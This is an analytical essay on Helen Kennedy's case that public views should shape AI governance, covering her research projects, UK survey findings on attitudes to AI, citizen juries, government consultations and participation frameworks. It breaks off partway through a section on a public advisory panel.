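# Helen Kennedy's argument that public views should shape AI governance

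## Who Helen Kennedy is and what the argument claims

Helen Kennedy is Professor of Digital Society at the University of Sheffield, in England, and has spent more than twenty years studying how people experience digital technology in everyday life. She argues that members of the public should have a much larger part in shaping artificial intelligence (AI) than they have now. She made the argument most briefly in 2024, when she became the lead of a research project, Public Voices in AI. She said in the university's announcement, *New UKRI project aims to ensure that public voices are front and centre*, that public voices need to inform AI research, development and policy "much more than they ...". Public voices here are the views, experiences and judgements that members of the public bring to decisions about AI.

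The sentence makes a factual claim, that public voices have too little influence on AI today, and a normative one, that they should have more. The verb "inform" is mild, since a ministry or a company can consider the public's views and still decide against them. Kennedy does not specify how much influence would be enough, and she does not ask for a veto. Her claim is broad in scope, though, covering the universities and laboratories that do the research, the companies that build the systems and the governments that write the rules.

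Kennedy went further in *Towards an equitable digital society*, an Academia Europaea interview from November 2024. She said societies should be ready to "pause or abolish" uses of technology that clash with their values, provided that the "we" who hold those values is inclusive. The power to stop a system is much stronger than a chance to inform the people who run it, and Kennedy did not say in the interview who should hold that power.

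### From data to AI

Much of Kennedy's early career concerned people whom institutions overlook rather than AI. According to the University of Sheffield's profile *Professor Helen Kennedy FBA FacSS (she/her)*, she worked for a few years with street children in Paraguay, adapting the methods of the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who wanted learners to examine their own circumstances instead of passively receiving lessons. She was also a web designer. Between 2006 and 2012 she worked with designers and with the accessibility arm of W3C, the body that sets web standards, on making the web usable for people with learning disabilities. The university says this research led to changes in international accessibility guidance.

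She then turned to data practices, meaning the systematic collection, analysis and sharing of data, and what results from them. She studied the mining of social media posts and what users thought of it, and then led Living With Data, a project on how people know, experience and perceive data practices. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, gave the project about £300,000 from September 2019 to December 2021. The project examined the data practices of organisations including the BBC and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs much of the British benefits system. Kennedy also joined the department's Methods Advisory Group, which supports its use of analytical methods, so she has made her case partly from inside the kind of institution she wants to change.

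Kennedy's argument about AI draws on the findings of Living With Data. Disadvantaged and minority groups often saw data uses differently from everyone else, sometimes more favourably and sometimes less. Black, Asian and other racially minoritised people trusted the police's uses of data less than White people did, for example, while disabled people were more positive than others about the re-use of health data. In the Academia Europaea interview, Kennedy warned against reading such results as a direct effect of belonging to a group. She said that people's characteristics shape their experiences, which in turn shape how they see data. She concluded that there is no singular "public", and that those who make digital policy and systems should regularly consult diverse publics. Kennedy and her colleagues habitually use the plural as a reminder that different groups experience a technology differently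 and hold different views of it.

Kennedy's 2024 claim takes two further steps. The first is to treat AI as the latest in a series of technologies, after the web, social media and big data, that raise much the same questions about who benefits and who has power. If that is right, research on how people see police databases or benefit checks is a fair guide to how they will see AI in the same places. It is a less certain guide to how they will see general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which people choose to use for their own purposes. The second step is from describing what people think to claiming that someone ought to act on it. A survey can show that groups disagree about data, but that obligation needs a separate argument.

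### The question of a good digital society

Kennedy directs the Digital Good Network, which the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the UK's public funder of social science, is supporting with £4 million from 2022 to 2027. The network asks what a good digital society would look like and how to get there. In *We’re more and more aware of digital harms*, a London School of Economics blog post, Kennedy (2023) explained that this question is hard because well-intentioned technologies can cause harm. In 2020, the UK government backed an algorithm to determine school exam results during the pandemic, and the algorithm marked down pupils from state schools. Doorbell cameras and apps for tracking relatives are meant to improve safety at home, but abusive partners use them for control.

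In the post, Kennedy wanted social science to lead, with help from designers, engineers, computer scientists and "other disciplines and sectors". She did not explicitly give ordinary members of the public a part in deciding what "good" means, although she had been studying their perceptions for years.

*What Do We Mean When We Talk About a Good Digital Society?* (Hale, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper for the British Academy, made listening to diverse users the first of its three recommendations. Kennedy is one of its twelve authors, who together form the network's management team. They start by observing that governments, companies and charities all run projects "for good" without saying what the good is. Philosophers disagree about it, and so do people of different politics. The dominant definitions come from the global North, favour the individual over the community, and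 often leave out the views of the disadvantaged groups whom harmful technology can affect most. So before anyone can judge whether a technology is good, someone has to settle who gets to decide that and whom it should be good for.

Some critics would drop the word "good". They think it is so broad that it can describe any AI system, which makes it useful to companies that want to look virtuous, and they would rather talk about justice or ask whether a system shifts power. Hale and colleagues accept this danger, which they call "goodness-washing", but give two reasons to keep the word. Research with members of the public, some of it Kennedy's, found people using "good" and "fair" to express the same worries about injustice that the critics have, and a friendly word makes policymakers and companies more willing to join the discussion. The first reason is a sound defence of the public's use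 of the word, but it does less to answer the worry about companies. With the second, Hale and colleagues come close to conceding that worry, because a word everyone can accept doesn't commit anyone to much.

The paper also contains a more demanding idea of public influence than Kennedy's 2024 sentence. At a network meeting that January, the scholar Charlton McIlwain distinguished several ways of doing good. Doing good *for* a community means that experts impose their own version of what it needs. Doing good *with* a community means acting as its ally and respecting its experience. Doing good *by* a community, McIlwain argued, means handing it control of the resources and of the definition of good. Another speaker, Lexi Webster, added doing good *as* a community, where its members act for themselves. Hale and colleagues side with the last two, in which people do much more than inform somebody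 else's decision. Yet the paper recommends only that the views of diverse users, "especially those most negatively impacted", must inform both the understanding of a good digital society and the principles for judging technologies. Its other two recommendations, to consider context and to work from general principles, are in tension, as Hale and colleagues partly acknowledge when they ask whether principles can still apply outside the settings that produced them.

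At the time, the network planned to turn all this into a Digital Good Index for evaluating new technologies. In 2025 it offered a list of questions instead of a score. Tinsman and colleagues, including Kennedy, addressed the list to policymakers, developers and community groups in a working paper, *Evaluating the societal outcomes of digital technologies* (2025). They asked that people who are affected by a technology, but whom its makers seldom hear from, take part in answering the questions.

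### Public Voices in AI

Kennedy also belongs to a six-member working group on public participation at Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a national research programme. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, chairs the group. According to RAi UK, the group exists to make space for citizens to deliberate about AI, to commission small studies and to plan a larger exercise in public participation. It holds that research on public attitudes must come early in policymaking to contribute anything.

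Kennedy pursued that interest on a larger scale in Public Voices in AI, a project she led with support from the sociologist Ros Williams. It ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with £850,000 from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body to which the ESRC belongs. The University of Sheffield's film page *Public Voices in AI* credits the funding to two programmes, Responsible AI UK and the Arts and Humanities Research Council's BRAID, and lists a project team of eighteen. The Digital Good Network's partners were the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies the social effects of data and AI), the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the consultancy Elgon Social Research and University College London.

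Susan Oman of Sheffield led the project's review of existing evidence on what people think of AI. Other colleagues ran surveys of 3,513 members of the public and 4,260 experts, according to Oman and Cannizzaro's slides *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public voices in AI* strand, community researchers in Belfast, Southampton and the London borough of Lambeth talked to people researchers do not normally ask. They began with what those people wanted for their communities before bringing in AI. The team also produced guidance for organisations that want to involve the public, and a panel of six members of the public advised the project throughout.

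Up to £195,000, a little under a quarter of the budget, was for participatory projects with groups that are harmed by AI or have little say in it. The University of Sheffield named welfare, borders and policing as areas where this harm falls unequally. The fund opened on 31 May 2024 and closed on 20 June, and three weeks is a short time for a small community organisation with no staff to write bids.

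The project was aimed at three audiences: people already committed to responsible AI; members of the public, especially those whom AI affects most; and researchers, developers and policymakers who had yet to be persuaded. Kennedy's claim depends most on the last group, since they make many of the decisions that public voices are supposed to inform. Oman and Cannizzaro list several outcomes, including that policy documents and industry codes should cite more evidence of public views. Citations are easy to count but are a weak measure of influence, because a department can cite a survey that had no effect on its decisions.

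### Consultation, deliberation and participation

"Inform" covers several quite different arrangements. Suppose a town council wants to change a bus route.

In a consultation, the council publishes the new route, asks for comments by the end of the month and then makes the decision itself. People respond to a proposal that somebody else has written.

With a deliberative method, the council recruits perhaps twenty residents of different ages, incomes and neighbourhoods. Over two weekends they hear from transport planners, drivers and shopkeepers, discuss the question and agree on a recommendation. The group is small, but its members know far more about buses by the end, and they have had to respond to each other's arguments. A well-known version is the citizen jury, in which the panel questions expert witnesses. The method has also been used for AI. Connected by Data's *Involving the public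 in AI policymaking* describes a People's Panel on AI that met in November 2023 to follow and review the debates taking place at the time.

A participatory method involves residents before planners propose a route, so that they help choose the question as well as answer it. They may tell the planners that the daytime route is fine and that the problem is getting home from the hospital after 8 pm. They also survey their neighbours and help draw up the timetable.

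These methods differ in what people do, but this does not determine how much power people have. A council can ignore a jury's recommendation as easily as a letter of complaint, or it can promise beforehand to adopt whatever the jury decides. The project's guidance, as described in RAi UK's *Public Voices in AI*, therefore arranges ways of involving people on a scale from "low power" to "high power". Kennedy's 2024 sentence is compatible with any point on that scale.

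### Whose words are whose

Few of the texts that make this case are Kennedy's alone. The exceptions are the 2023 blog post, her quoted statement in the university's 2024 announcement, and her answers in the Academia Europaea interview. The rest of the announcement, including the remark that public voice is "frequently missing from conversations about AI", is unsigned, so it is the project's position and can't be quoted as hers. She wrote the British Academy paper and the 2025 working paper with eleven co-authors each, and the Living With Data survey report with six.

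Colleagues wrote much of what came out of Public Voices in AI, and some of it closely resembles Kennedy's own argument. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) published the community research, which found low public confidence in the direction of AI policy. In the institute's summary, participants made a "forceful case" for policy made with public consent. Oman, rather than Kennedy, argued in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* that listening to people from all walks of life will improve AI and is also the right thing to do. Kennedy led the project and presumably agrees.

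Her own work in 2025 returned to the network's broader question. On 30 April she and Williams gave an online talk on the difficulty of asking what digital society people want. The abstract, in Tech Jobs for Good's *Digital good in progress* (2025), lists generative AI, social media and biometric surveillance among the technologies whose harms researchers have already identified. Kennedy and Williams argued that identifying harms tells people what to avoid but not what to aim for.

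She was also third author of *Feeding the machine* (Bates, Fratczak, Kennedy and two other colleagues, 2025), an article on people who work alongside AI. The team studied 65 practitioners in pharmaceuticals, higher education and the arts through interviews, focus groups and observation. They found that AI systems' need for training data often leads to pressure on such practitioners to produce it. The people with a stake in AI therefore include lecturers and artists whose work goes into making a system, as well as benefit claimants whom a system assesses.

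In a white paper published on 6 July 2026, Kennedy's colleague Oman and partners from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data and the ISWE Foundation built on the project's work by calling for a permanent "citizens' track" in the United Nations' discussions of AI governance. AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and organisational decisions that determine how AI is built and used. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) presents the collection of supporting cases as a direct response to the evidence review from Public Voices in AI. It does not name Kennedy among those making the proposal.

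## Why public views should count, and whose should count most

Kennedy has not set out her case as a formal argument. The five numbered premises below are a reconstruction based on her own statements, the unsigned announcement of Public Voices in AI, and an article by her colleague Susan Oman.

1. Public voices are mostly missing from decisions about AI.
2. AI's harms fall unequally, for example in welfare, at borders and in policing.
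3. People with resources and social capital shape AI, while the people it harms most seldom do.
4. People's experience holds knowledge that decision-makers lack, so listening to it improves AI.
5. Those who build and govern AI owe a say to the people whose lives it will change.

If all five are true, the public should have more influence than it does, and the most affected groups have a special claim to be included.

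The first premise is the factual half of Kennedy's 2024 claim. The second and third come from the University of Sheffield's announcement, which describes a "participation gap" between people with the social capital to help shape AI and people without it. Kennedy made a point close to the second premise in the university's announcement of the Living With Data findings, where she said that there was widespread concern about discriminatory data systems and that some uses of data, such as those that deepen inequalities, need to stop.

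The fourth and fifth premises restate Oman's argument that listening to people improves AI and is also the right thing to do. She tied the second point to how much AI is expected to change people's lives. Kennedy's closest text to this argument is *Public understanding and perceptions of data practices* (2020), a review of earlier research that she wrote with Oman and other colleagues. They concluded that data governance needs to start with the experiences and perceptions of the people it affects.

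Oman's two reasons would justify different amounts of consultation. If developers consult people to learn from them, they can stop once the answers bring nothing new, or not consult anyone if a statistical audit would reveal the same faults. But if developers owe people a say, they must consult them even in those cases, because the obligation does not depend on what people know.

### How far public voices are missing

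In October and November 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK adults from a randomly recruited panel for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Half said that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 27 per cent said that they did. The share who felt unrepresented was 57 per cent among people aged 65 to 74 and 40 per cent among those aged 18 to 24.

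This measures whether people feel represented, which can differ from how widely their government consulted them. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), a study from Nokia Bell Labs, offers a more direct comparison. It found a significant gap between the priorities of influential figures in AI and those of some members of the American public, and the gap was widest for older influencers and billionaires.

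At a conference in March 2024, someone asked Angela McLean, the British Government's Chief Scientific Adviser, what role public voice had in decisions about AI. According to the questioner's account in Connected by Data's *AI UK Conference* (2024), McLean talked only about using AI to analyse consultation responses, even when the moderator asked about citizens' juries. This is a single answer at a conference, so it is weak evidence about the government as a whole.

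Research on public opinion of AI is not scarce. Oman and her colleague Sara Cannizzaro collected 320 pieces of evidence on the subject. The first premise is therefore false for research. It is plausible for decisions, but nobody in the project counted how many decisions drew on that evidence.

### Unequal harm and unequal influence

Surveys of attitudes cannot show that AI harms some groups more than others, so Kennedy relies on other people's research for that evidence. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2020), in *Approaching public perceptions of datafication through the lens of inequality*, cite the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks on systems that predict child abuse. These systems treated hunger or a cold home as signs of risk, although both are often just signs of poverty. They also counted calls from worried neighbours, and people are more likely to report concerns about Black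 neighbours than White ones. A family could therefore get a higher risk score for being poor or Black without anyone intending it.

The study concerned a much milder use of data. In 2018 the BBC began requiring people to sign in to its online services, which let it record what they watched. Kennedy and her co-authors held 11 focus groups with 68 people in two northern English cities, most of them from groups that the BBC wanted to serve better. The researchers asked what participants already knew about the BBC's data practices, explained those practices and then asked how participants felt about them. The repository record lists the BBC as a funder, and Jones worked in the BBC's research department.

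Most participants over 65 struggled to understand what the BBC did with the data, as did young people with mild learning disabilities. Both groups still had strong and often suspicious feelings about it. Some participants living in poverty talked readily about television and newspapers but went quiet when the conversation moved to data-driven services that they could not afford to use. The researchers thought they were ashamed. If so, inviting poor people to speak is not enough to close the participation gap, because they may attend and still say less than others.

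Forty-eight of the study's 68 participants were White British, and racism and sexism did not come up as influences on people's views. Kennedy and her co-authors say that other participants, or a more contentious use of data, might have produced different results.

The 2024 survey covered more contentious uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing recruited extra people from groups that surveys tend to miss, so the sample included 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with few digital skills, 433 Asian respondents and 198 Black respondents. They asked everyone about eight uses of AI. For most of these, people on low incomes were less likely than others to think the benefits outweighed their concerns, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, ethnicity and digital skills.

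Ethnicity made a less consistent difference. Among Black respondents, 71 per cent were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, compared with 59 per cent of the public. But 80 per cent of Black respondents and 80 per cent of Asian respondents thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were beneficial, compared with 63 per cent of the public and 41 per cent of people with few digital skills. The answers about chatbots are probably the most out of date, since only 40 per cent of the public had used one at the time, but they show that disadvantaged groups were not uniformly hostile to AI.

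### What people know that decision-makers do not

The BBC focus groups contain a small example of the knowledge Oman has in mind. The researchers asked whether the BBC should use sign-in data to catch people watching without a TV licence. One retired woman replied that the people who didn't pay were probably young and out of work, and asked where the jobs were for them. Sign-in data might show who had not paid, and she offered a guess about why.

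*How people connect fairness and equity when they talk about data uses* (Kennedy, Ditchfield, Oman and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study, which gave participants more information before asking for their views. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 112 UK residents, first showing them diagrams of six real data uses at the Department for Work and Pensions, the BBC and the National Health Service. A companion article, *What ifs* (Ditchfield, Oman and colleagues, 2024), describes the method. The department and the BBC chose their own examples, which may have kept out the most troubling ones.

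Some scholars dislike the word "fairness" because they think it hides the power relations that cause harm. They prefer "equity", which takes account of people's unequal starting points. The participants did not distinguish between the two, and Kennedy and her co-authors call this a kind of everyday solidarity. Ditchfield and colleagues noticed that participants also kept asking what would happen if an organisation later used the data for something else, if the political situation changed, or if the system excluded people from minority groups. They asked these questions, which a designer could act on, after hearing how the systems worked, so they were doing more than filling gaps in their knowledge.

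In *Making good*, O’Keeffe (2025) reports on community research with 47 participants in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. The participants saw economic growth as only one part of the public good, along with fairness, social connection and services that let people live meaningful lives. They doubted that programmes which start from technical solutions would do much for social problems. They wanted AI to benefit everyone and protect the most vulnerable.

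The researchers drew up four expectations from these discussions and developed them with participants at a final workshop. AI should be equitable, care for human and community needs, take account of future generations, and be used only where it is necessary and effective. Few developers would object to these expectations, so they would not settle many disputes about a particular system. Participants also made a more specific demand, that communities have more control over how AI enters their lives, which concerns decision-making power rather than knowledge.

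These studies show that members of the public notice and care about things that a designer might miss. That makes the fourth premise likely, but it doesn't establish that listening to people "improves AI", because none of the studies tested whether a system worked better after its designers had done so.

### More attention or more weight

Most people could favour a system while a minority, whom it harms, rejects it. The 2024 survey found something close to this with police facial recognition, in which software compares faces on camera with images of people the police are looking for. Of the public, 91 per cent thought it beneficial and 39 per cent were concerned about it. Concern rose to 57 per cent among Black respondents and 52 per cent among Asian respondents, and more than 60 per cent of each group worried about false accusations. But people can be concerned about a system and still want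 the police to have it. The conflict would be real if most Black residents of a city wanted the cameras gone, because the software misidentified them more often than others, while most of the city wanted to keep them.

The city could give Black residents more attention by seeking out their views, reporting their answers separately, checking how often the software misidentifies people of each ethnicity, and responding to what it heard. A simple count of opinions would include none of these steps. Even if all 198 Black respondents in the national survey had opposed facial recognition, the unweighted total would have moved by less than six percentage points. The city might still keep the cameras after giving Black residents this attention.

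Giving Black residents more weight would mean counting their objection for more than their share of the population, perhaps to the point of a veto. The five premises don't justify this. Unequal harm and unequal influence are good reasons to seek people out. Their knowledge is a reason to defer to them about what a mistaken police stop is like, but they have no special knowledge of how many robberies the cameras help to solve. The premise that people are due a say comes closest to justifying more weight, if one adds that people should have more say the more they stand to lose. Kennedy has not stated such a principle, and it would be hard to apply, since victims of crime also have a lot to lose.

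In most of their writing, Kennedy and her colleagues ask for attention to particular groups. The announcement promised to "centre" the people most affected, and the 2020 review told practitioners to listen to minority and marginalised groups. Kennedy goes further when she says that data uses which deepen inequalities need to stop, but her reason there is the harm itself. If the cameras cause wrongful stops, that is a reason to fix or remove them whatever most Black residents think, and a court can protect people from discrimination without giving anyone's opinion extra weight.

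### Objections

Only 18 per cent of people in the 2024 survey had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits, so one could reasonably ask what the other 82 per cent could add to a decision about this use.

One answer is that people learn. In Smart Data Research UK's *SDR UK Public Dialogue report 2025* (2025), participants began with little knowledge of research that uses data such as shopping records, and with some suspicion of it, but became more enthusiastic as they learned more. Computer Weekly quoted a woman who had never expected to have coherent opinions on such a technical subject but found she had a lot to say. In Kennedy's Living With Data research, however, the people who knew most about data uses were the most concerned, so officials can't assume that worry comes from ignorance. Members of the public who worked on Public Voices in AI argued in Connected by Data's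 *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025) that the government must inform people about AI, and pointed to national education programmes in other countries.

This answer has its limits. Some participants in the BBC study could not follow the explanations, and Kennedy and her co-authors suggested engaging them through their feelings instead. Although feelings are good evidence of what matters to people, they are poor evidence of how a system works. One man feared that giving the BBC his postcode would allow someone to track him. His fear is a reason for the BBC to explain why it wants postcodes, but it does not show that the BBC tracks anyone. Most people's everyday experience will also not help much with a question such as whether a new model is safe to release, so the case for involving them there has to rest on their right to a say.

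Public opinion is also unstable. Concern about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44 per cent in the 2022–23 survey to 59 per cent in 2024, although differences between the samples make the comparison uncertain. Answers depend on wording and context too. In their review, Kennedy, Oman and colleagues found that people trusted the police with their data but did not trust automated decisions in criminal justice, and they warned policymakers not to take headline findings at face value.

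Some apparent contradictions arise because people see two sides of a question, as many did with facial recognition. Other views hold steady, such as the strong preference in both surveys for AI decisions that come with an explanation. In 2024 only 8 per cent thought accuracy mattered more. A government could reasonably rely on a preference like that, but it would be rash to rely on a single poll, or on enthusiasm that grew during a dialogue whose sponsor had its own data services to develop.

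Elections alone don't give the public an adequate voice in how AI is governed. A general election combines hundreds of issues in one vote, so it can't convey a view about a benefits system that most voters have never heard of. Many of the people whom a border system assesses can't vote in the country that runs it, and the public doesn't elect companies at all. Parthasarathy and Katzman (2024), in *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, argue that governments' and companies' past efforts have done little for marginalised people, who should not have to leave their fates to more "tinkering".

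The minister still has a point about who should take the final decision, and the public seems to agree. In the 2024 survey, 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of a harmful AI product. When asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, 58 per cent chose an independent regulator. An oversight committee with citizen members was the choice of 30 per cent in England and 48 per cent in Northern Ireland, where the sample was small. People can feel unrepresented and still want officials to oversee AI. These answers fit Kennedy's modest verb "inform" better than they fit a transfer of power to communities.

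Members of affected groups also disagree with each other. The survey's "Asian" category combined people of Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese backgrounds, and the researchers acknowledged that such broad labels hide differences. Kennedy's use of the word "publics" is meant to address this problem, and disagreement within a group is a reason to hear from more of its members. But such disagreement is a bigger problem for the idea that a group's views should get extra weight. If Black residents disagree about facial recognition, a city can still listen to them, but it has no single view of theirs to give extra weight.

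Public views are evidence of what people want, and what people want may be wrong. In Living With Data, only 5 per cent supported companies profiting from personal data, but that does not by itself make the profit unjust. Defenders of public voice can reply that people deserve a hearing even when they are mistaken, as a defendant does in court. The Ada Lovelace Institute takes this position in its founding principle that nobody can make legitimate decisions about AI without the views and experiences of the people it affects most. Legitimacy in this sense depends on how someone makes a decision, so a legitimate decision can still be a bad one.

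Kennedy wants legitimacy, but she also wants harmful uses of data to stop. She therefore has two standards, what the public thinks and what reduces inequality, and she does not say which should prevail when they conflict. Her finding that people connect fairness with equity suggests that such conflicts may be rare. But 85 per cent of the people in that study came from at least one disadvantaged group, and people with more comfortable lives might have made the connection less often.

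## Which ways of hearing the public are good enough

Findings about public views of AI depend a good deal on who asks, whom they ask and how. Kennedy has not said which methods are good enough, so the best guide to her standards is how she and her colleagues judge other people's research and carry out their own.

### What surveys can hide

For their evidence review, Oman and Cannizzaro asked who did each piece of research, who paid for it, whom the researchers questioned and what they concluded. In their slides, Oman and Cannizzaro give the number of items as around 350 rather than 320.

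People who compile such reviews usually search databases for keywords and discard studies that fall below a quality standard. In *Assuring Inclusive AI*, Oman (2025) objects that the usual standards favour representative samples and randomised trials. This excludes small participatory studies, and often people whom other research also misses. According to the review's conference abstract, the team also planned to follow up the sources behind each publication, and to extend the framework from the 2020 review that Kennedy led.

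Oman reported that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find that the public is positive too, while critics tend to find concern. She saw the same tendency in research on particular technologies, such as facial recognition, so it may not be due only to enthusiasts choosing to study medical scans and critics choosing to study police cameras. She concluded that researchers' motives and methods affect what they find. Some researchers could also have become critics because of what people told them.

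How researchers report their findings also matters. Oman gives the example of a finding from the United States that men and people who felt competent with technology were more comfortable with AI. Oman thinks policymakers should ask why other groups feel less comfortable rather than conclude that they need training, because the answer may have more to do with inequality than with skill. Often the published results don't even show which groups are uncomfortable, because researchers recruit people from under-represented groups and record their ethnicity or income, but never compare their answers with anyone else's.

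Oman's strongest criticism is of "inclusion washing", her term for involving a group in research to give an impression of acceptance. She describes a study which found that Black women supported the use of AI in breast cancer diagnosis. By her account, the researchers approached only Black women and worded the questions to make this finding easy to claim. Other research suggests that Black women suffer most from misdiagnosis and that doctors often do not take them seriously. A health service could therefore buy the system believing that it helps a group that does not really want it. Oman does not name the study, so her reading is hard to check. The fault lies in asking questions that leave people little room to object, not in questioning a single group, which projects funded by Public Voices in AI also did.

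### What governments do with comments

Even if surveys improved, officials could still ignore the results. In a consultation, officials at least ask for the public's views. Kennedy does not appear to have commented directly on government consultations about AI, but Oman has. When the US government invited "input from the public" on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, Oman noted that it addressed the request to "interested parties", and doubted that the government wanted to hear from a true range of publics.

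*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three earlier government consultations on AI. Australia received 510 submissions, about one for every 50,000 people. The US received 326, about one for every million people, and Colombia received 73, about one for every 700,000.

The Colombian ministry gave people just over a week to comment on its plan for ethical AI. More than half of those who replied were academics. Six days after the deadline, the ministry published a final version that kept the draft's structure and content, and said that citizens' comments had improved it. The American request for comments on AI models that anyone can download contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Individuals sent in about three-quarters of the replies, but most respondents answered only a few of the questions.

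Australia did more. Its officials took comments for two months, held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, and published an account of what they had heard. They also set up a temporary advisory group, partly in response to submissions. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, because none really changed its policies in light of the comments. This seems a little harsh on Australia, although the advisory group was made up of experts, so the main visible result of the consultation was more expert advice.

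One well-informed comment can be enough if officials only want to find mistakes in a draft, but a low number of comments matters a great deal if they then claim to know what the public thinks.

### The citizen jury of 2019

In *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022) describe a citizen jury they ran in the summer of 2019. They had already surveyed the British public about ways of managing personal data, and wanted to know why people preferred some ways to others and whether an informed discussion would change those preferences.

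A market research company recruited twelve people of varied ages, ethnicities and incomes, some with disabilities or health conditions. Each received a £70 voucher for the day. Citizen juries often last several days and hear a range of outside experts. Kennedy and her colleagues could not afford that, so Kennedy and Jones acted as the expert witnesses and Steedman led the discussion.

The jurors began with four kinds of system: personalised services, voice assistants, software that scores people, and facial recognition. They listed benefits and risks, then drafted 11 criteria for trusting such systems. Because critics complain that juries favour dispassionate argument and neglect emotion, the researchers also had jurors write their feelings on numbered sticky notes at set moments, to follow each person's mood through the day. After the first discussion the jurors were more worried than when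 they arrived, and nobody reported feeling more positive.

Kennedy then spoke for twenty minutes on five benefits and five risks of data-driven systems. The last risk was that people defer to such systems because they look objective. Most of the questions afterwards were about this risk. The jurors added six criteria to their list, four of them directly related to this risk. One was that data should inform decisions but not make them. But when the jurors individually ranked all 17 criteria, none of the new ones reached the overall top five.

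In the afternoon Jones presented five ways of managing personal data. The jurors ranked opting out of data collection first and a personal data store, which individuals control, second. Today's arrangement, in which people accept a company's terms of service, came third, although it had been by far the least popular choice in the survey. The researchers think it rose because the jurors had discussed at length how hard the alternatives would be to introduce. Data collectives, whose members manage their data together, came last. Some jurors had praised them as democratic, but others preferred to leave the job to experts. Discussing a question in depth does not necessarily make people want more community control.

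For the last fifteen minutes the jurors had to agree on five criteria for ethical, just and trusted systems. They chose the following:

- openness about how companies collect and use data, with companies held to account
- safeguards for the security of data
- individual control, including easy ways to update data, delete it or opt out
- regulation and sanctions, with countries working together
- "human fail-safes", however far the technology develops

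The jurors agreed quickly and merged several items so that the list would reflect each other's views. Kennedy and her colleagues value juries mainly for this informed, joint judgement, which a survey's separate answers cannot provide.

The researchers also argue that the wider enthusiasm for citizen juries "needs to be somewhat tempered", and they use their own jury as evidence. The jury's list of criteria included human fail-safes, which earlier research had not identified as something the public wanted. Kennedy and her colleagues trace the idea to Kennedy's decision to end her talk with the risk of deferring to machines. Steedman also influenced the list by turning long spoken comments into short criteria. A juror from the financial industry, whose knowledge of credit scoring the others followed closely, influenced it too.

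The researchers think outside experts would not have solved the problem, because every witness brings a background and makes choices. They mention a jury project at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, where the organisers stressed how accurate AI decisions were without acknowledging their limits. This may have led jurors to give too little thought to the value of explanations. Kennedy and her colleagues would keep the method, but they ask researchers to be open about their own part in it. They published the slides and notes from both talks.

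The jury's support for fail-safes is still hard to interpret. Fail-safes were not in the top five when jurors ranked the criteria individually, but they appeared in the list the group agreed on. Perhaps discussion persuaded jurors that fail-safes mattered, or perhaps nobody wanted to argue at the end of a long day. A second jury with different witnesses would have helped show which explanation was right.

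### From low power to high power

Kennedy and her colleagues ran the jury as research, so its recommendations did not decide anything. The project's framework for involving the public deals more directly with who decides, using a scale from low to high power. People Powered's *Resources for further reading* credits the framework to Reema Patel of Elgon Social Research, who was a member of Kennedy's project team. The framework covers different stages of making AI and, according to RAi UK, draws on two older models.

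The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published the ladder of citizen participation in 1969. It has eight rungs, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. Arnstein placed consultation in the middle and called it a form of tokenism, because people can speak but cannot make sure that anyone acts on what they say.

The other is the spectrum of the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body. Its five levels are inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower, and each comes with a promise to the public. The promise for "empower" is "We will implement what you decide." At the "inform" level, officials tell the public something, whereas Kennedy wants public voices to inform officials. The spectrum also implies less criticism of the lower levels than Arnstein's ladder does. Organisers use it to choose a level that suits their purpose,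 while Arnstein thought people on the lower rungs were getting too little.

Suppose a council plans to use AI to score benefit claims for possible fraud or error, and to give extra checks to claims with high scores. The council could involve the public at any of the five levels.

| Level | What the council does | What residents can change |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explains which data the software uses and how to challenge a score | Nothing in the plan |
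| Consult | Takes comments for six weeks, then reports what it heard | Details, if the council agrees |
| Involve | Works with claimants and welfare advisers from the first draft until after the launch | The problems that every version of the plan must address |
| Collaborate | Draws up the options with claimants, including some without AI | The options, and largely the choice between them |
| Empower | Promises to carry out what a panel of residents decides | The whole decision, including whether to score claims at all |

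A claimant with no fixed hours may have pay that changes every week, which the software might treat as a warning sign. If the council only informs her, she can challenge her score only after it has harmed her. In a consultation, she could point out the problem, provided she hears about the consultation within the six weeks. If the council involves her from the start, she can explain the problem before anyone buys the software. As a collaborator, she might suggest a simpler form for reporting irregular pay, which could prevent many of the errors without any AI. On a panel with the final say, she could vote to drop the scheme.

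Giving residents more power does not always give the claimant more power. If the panel represents the town, most of its members will not be claimants, and they may want tougher checks. A panel made up only of claimants would protect her better but would exclude the other people who pay for the benefits. The scale from low to high power measures how much power the council gives away but not who receives it.

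In practice, most organisers stay near the lower end. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado and colleagues, 2023) analysed 80 research papers on self-described participatory AI projects. Most of these projects consulted people on fairly narrow matters and gave them little power over the design.

### A panel and a shadow theatre

Public Voices in AI applied its ideas to its own work through a People's Advisory Panel. Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, recruited six members of the public in June 2024. All had taken part in earlier discussions of AI, and they lived in different parts of the UK. They met six times, mostly online, between July 2024 and February 2025. At one meeting they discussed which uses of AI the survey should cover, and at another which communities the proposed community projects had missed. They met government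 officials at one session.

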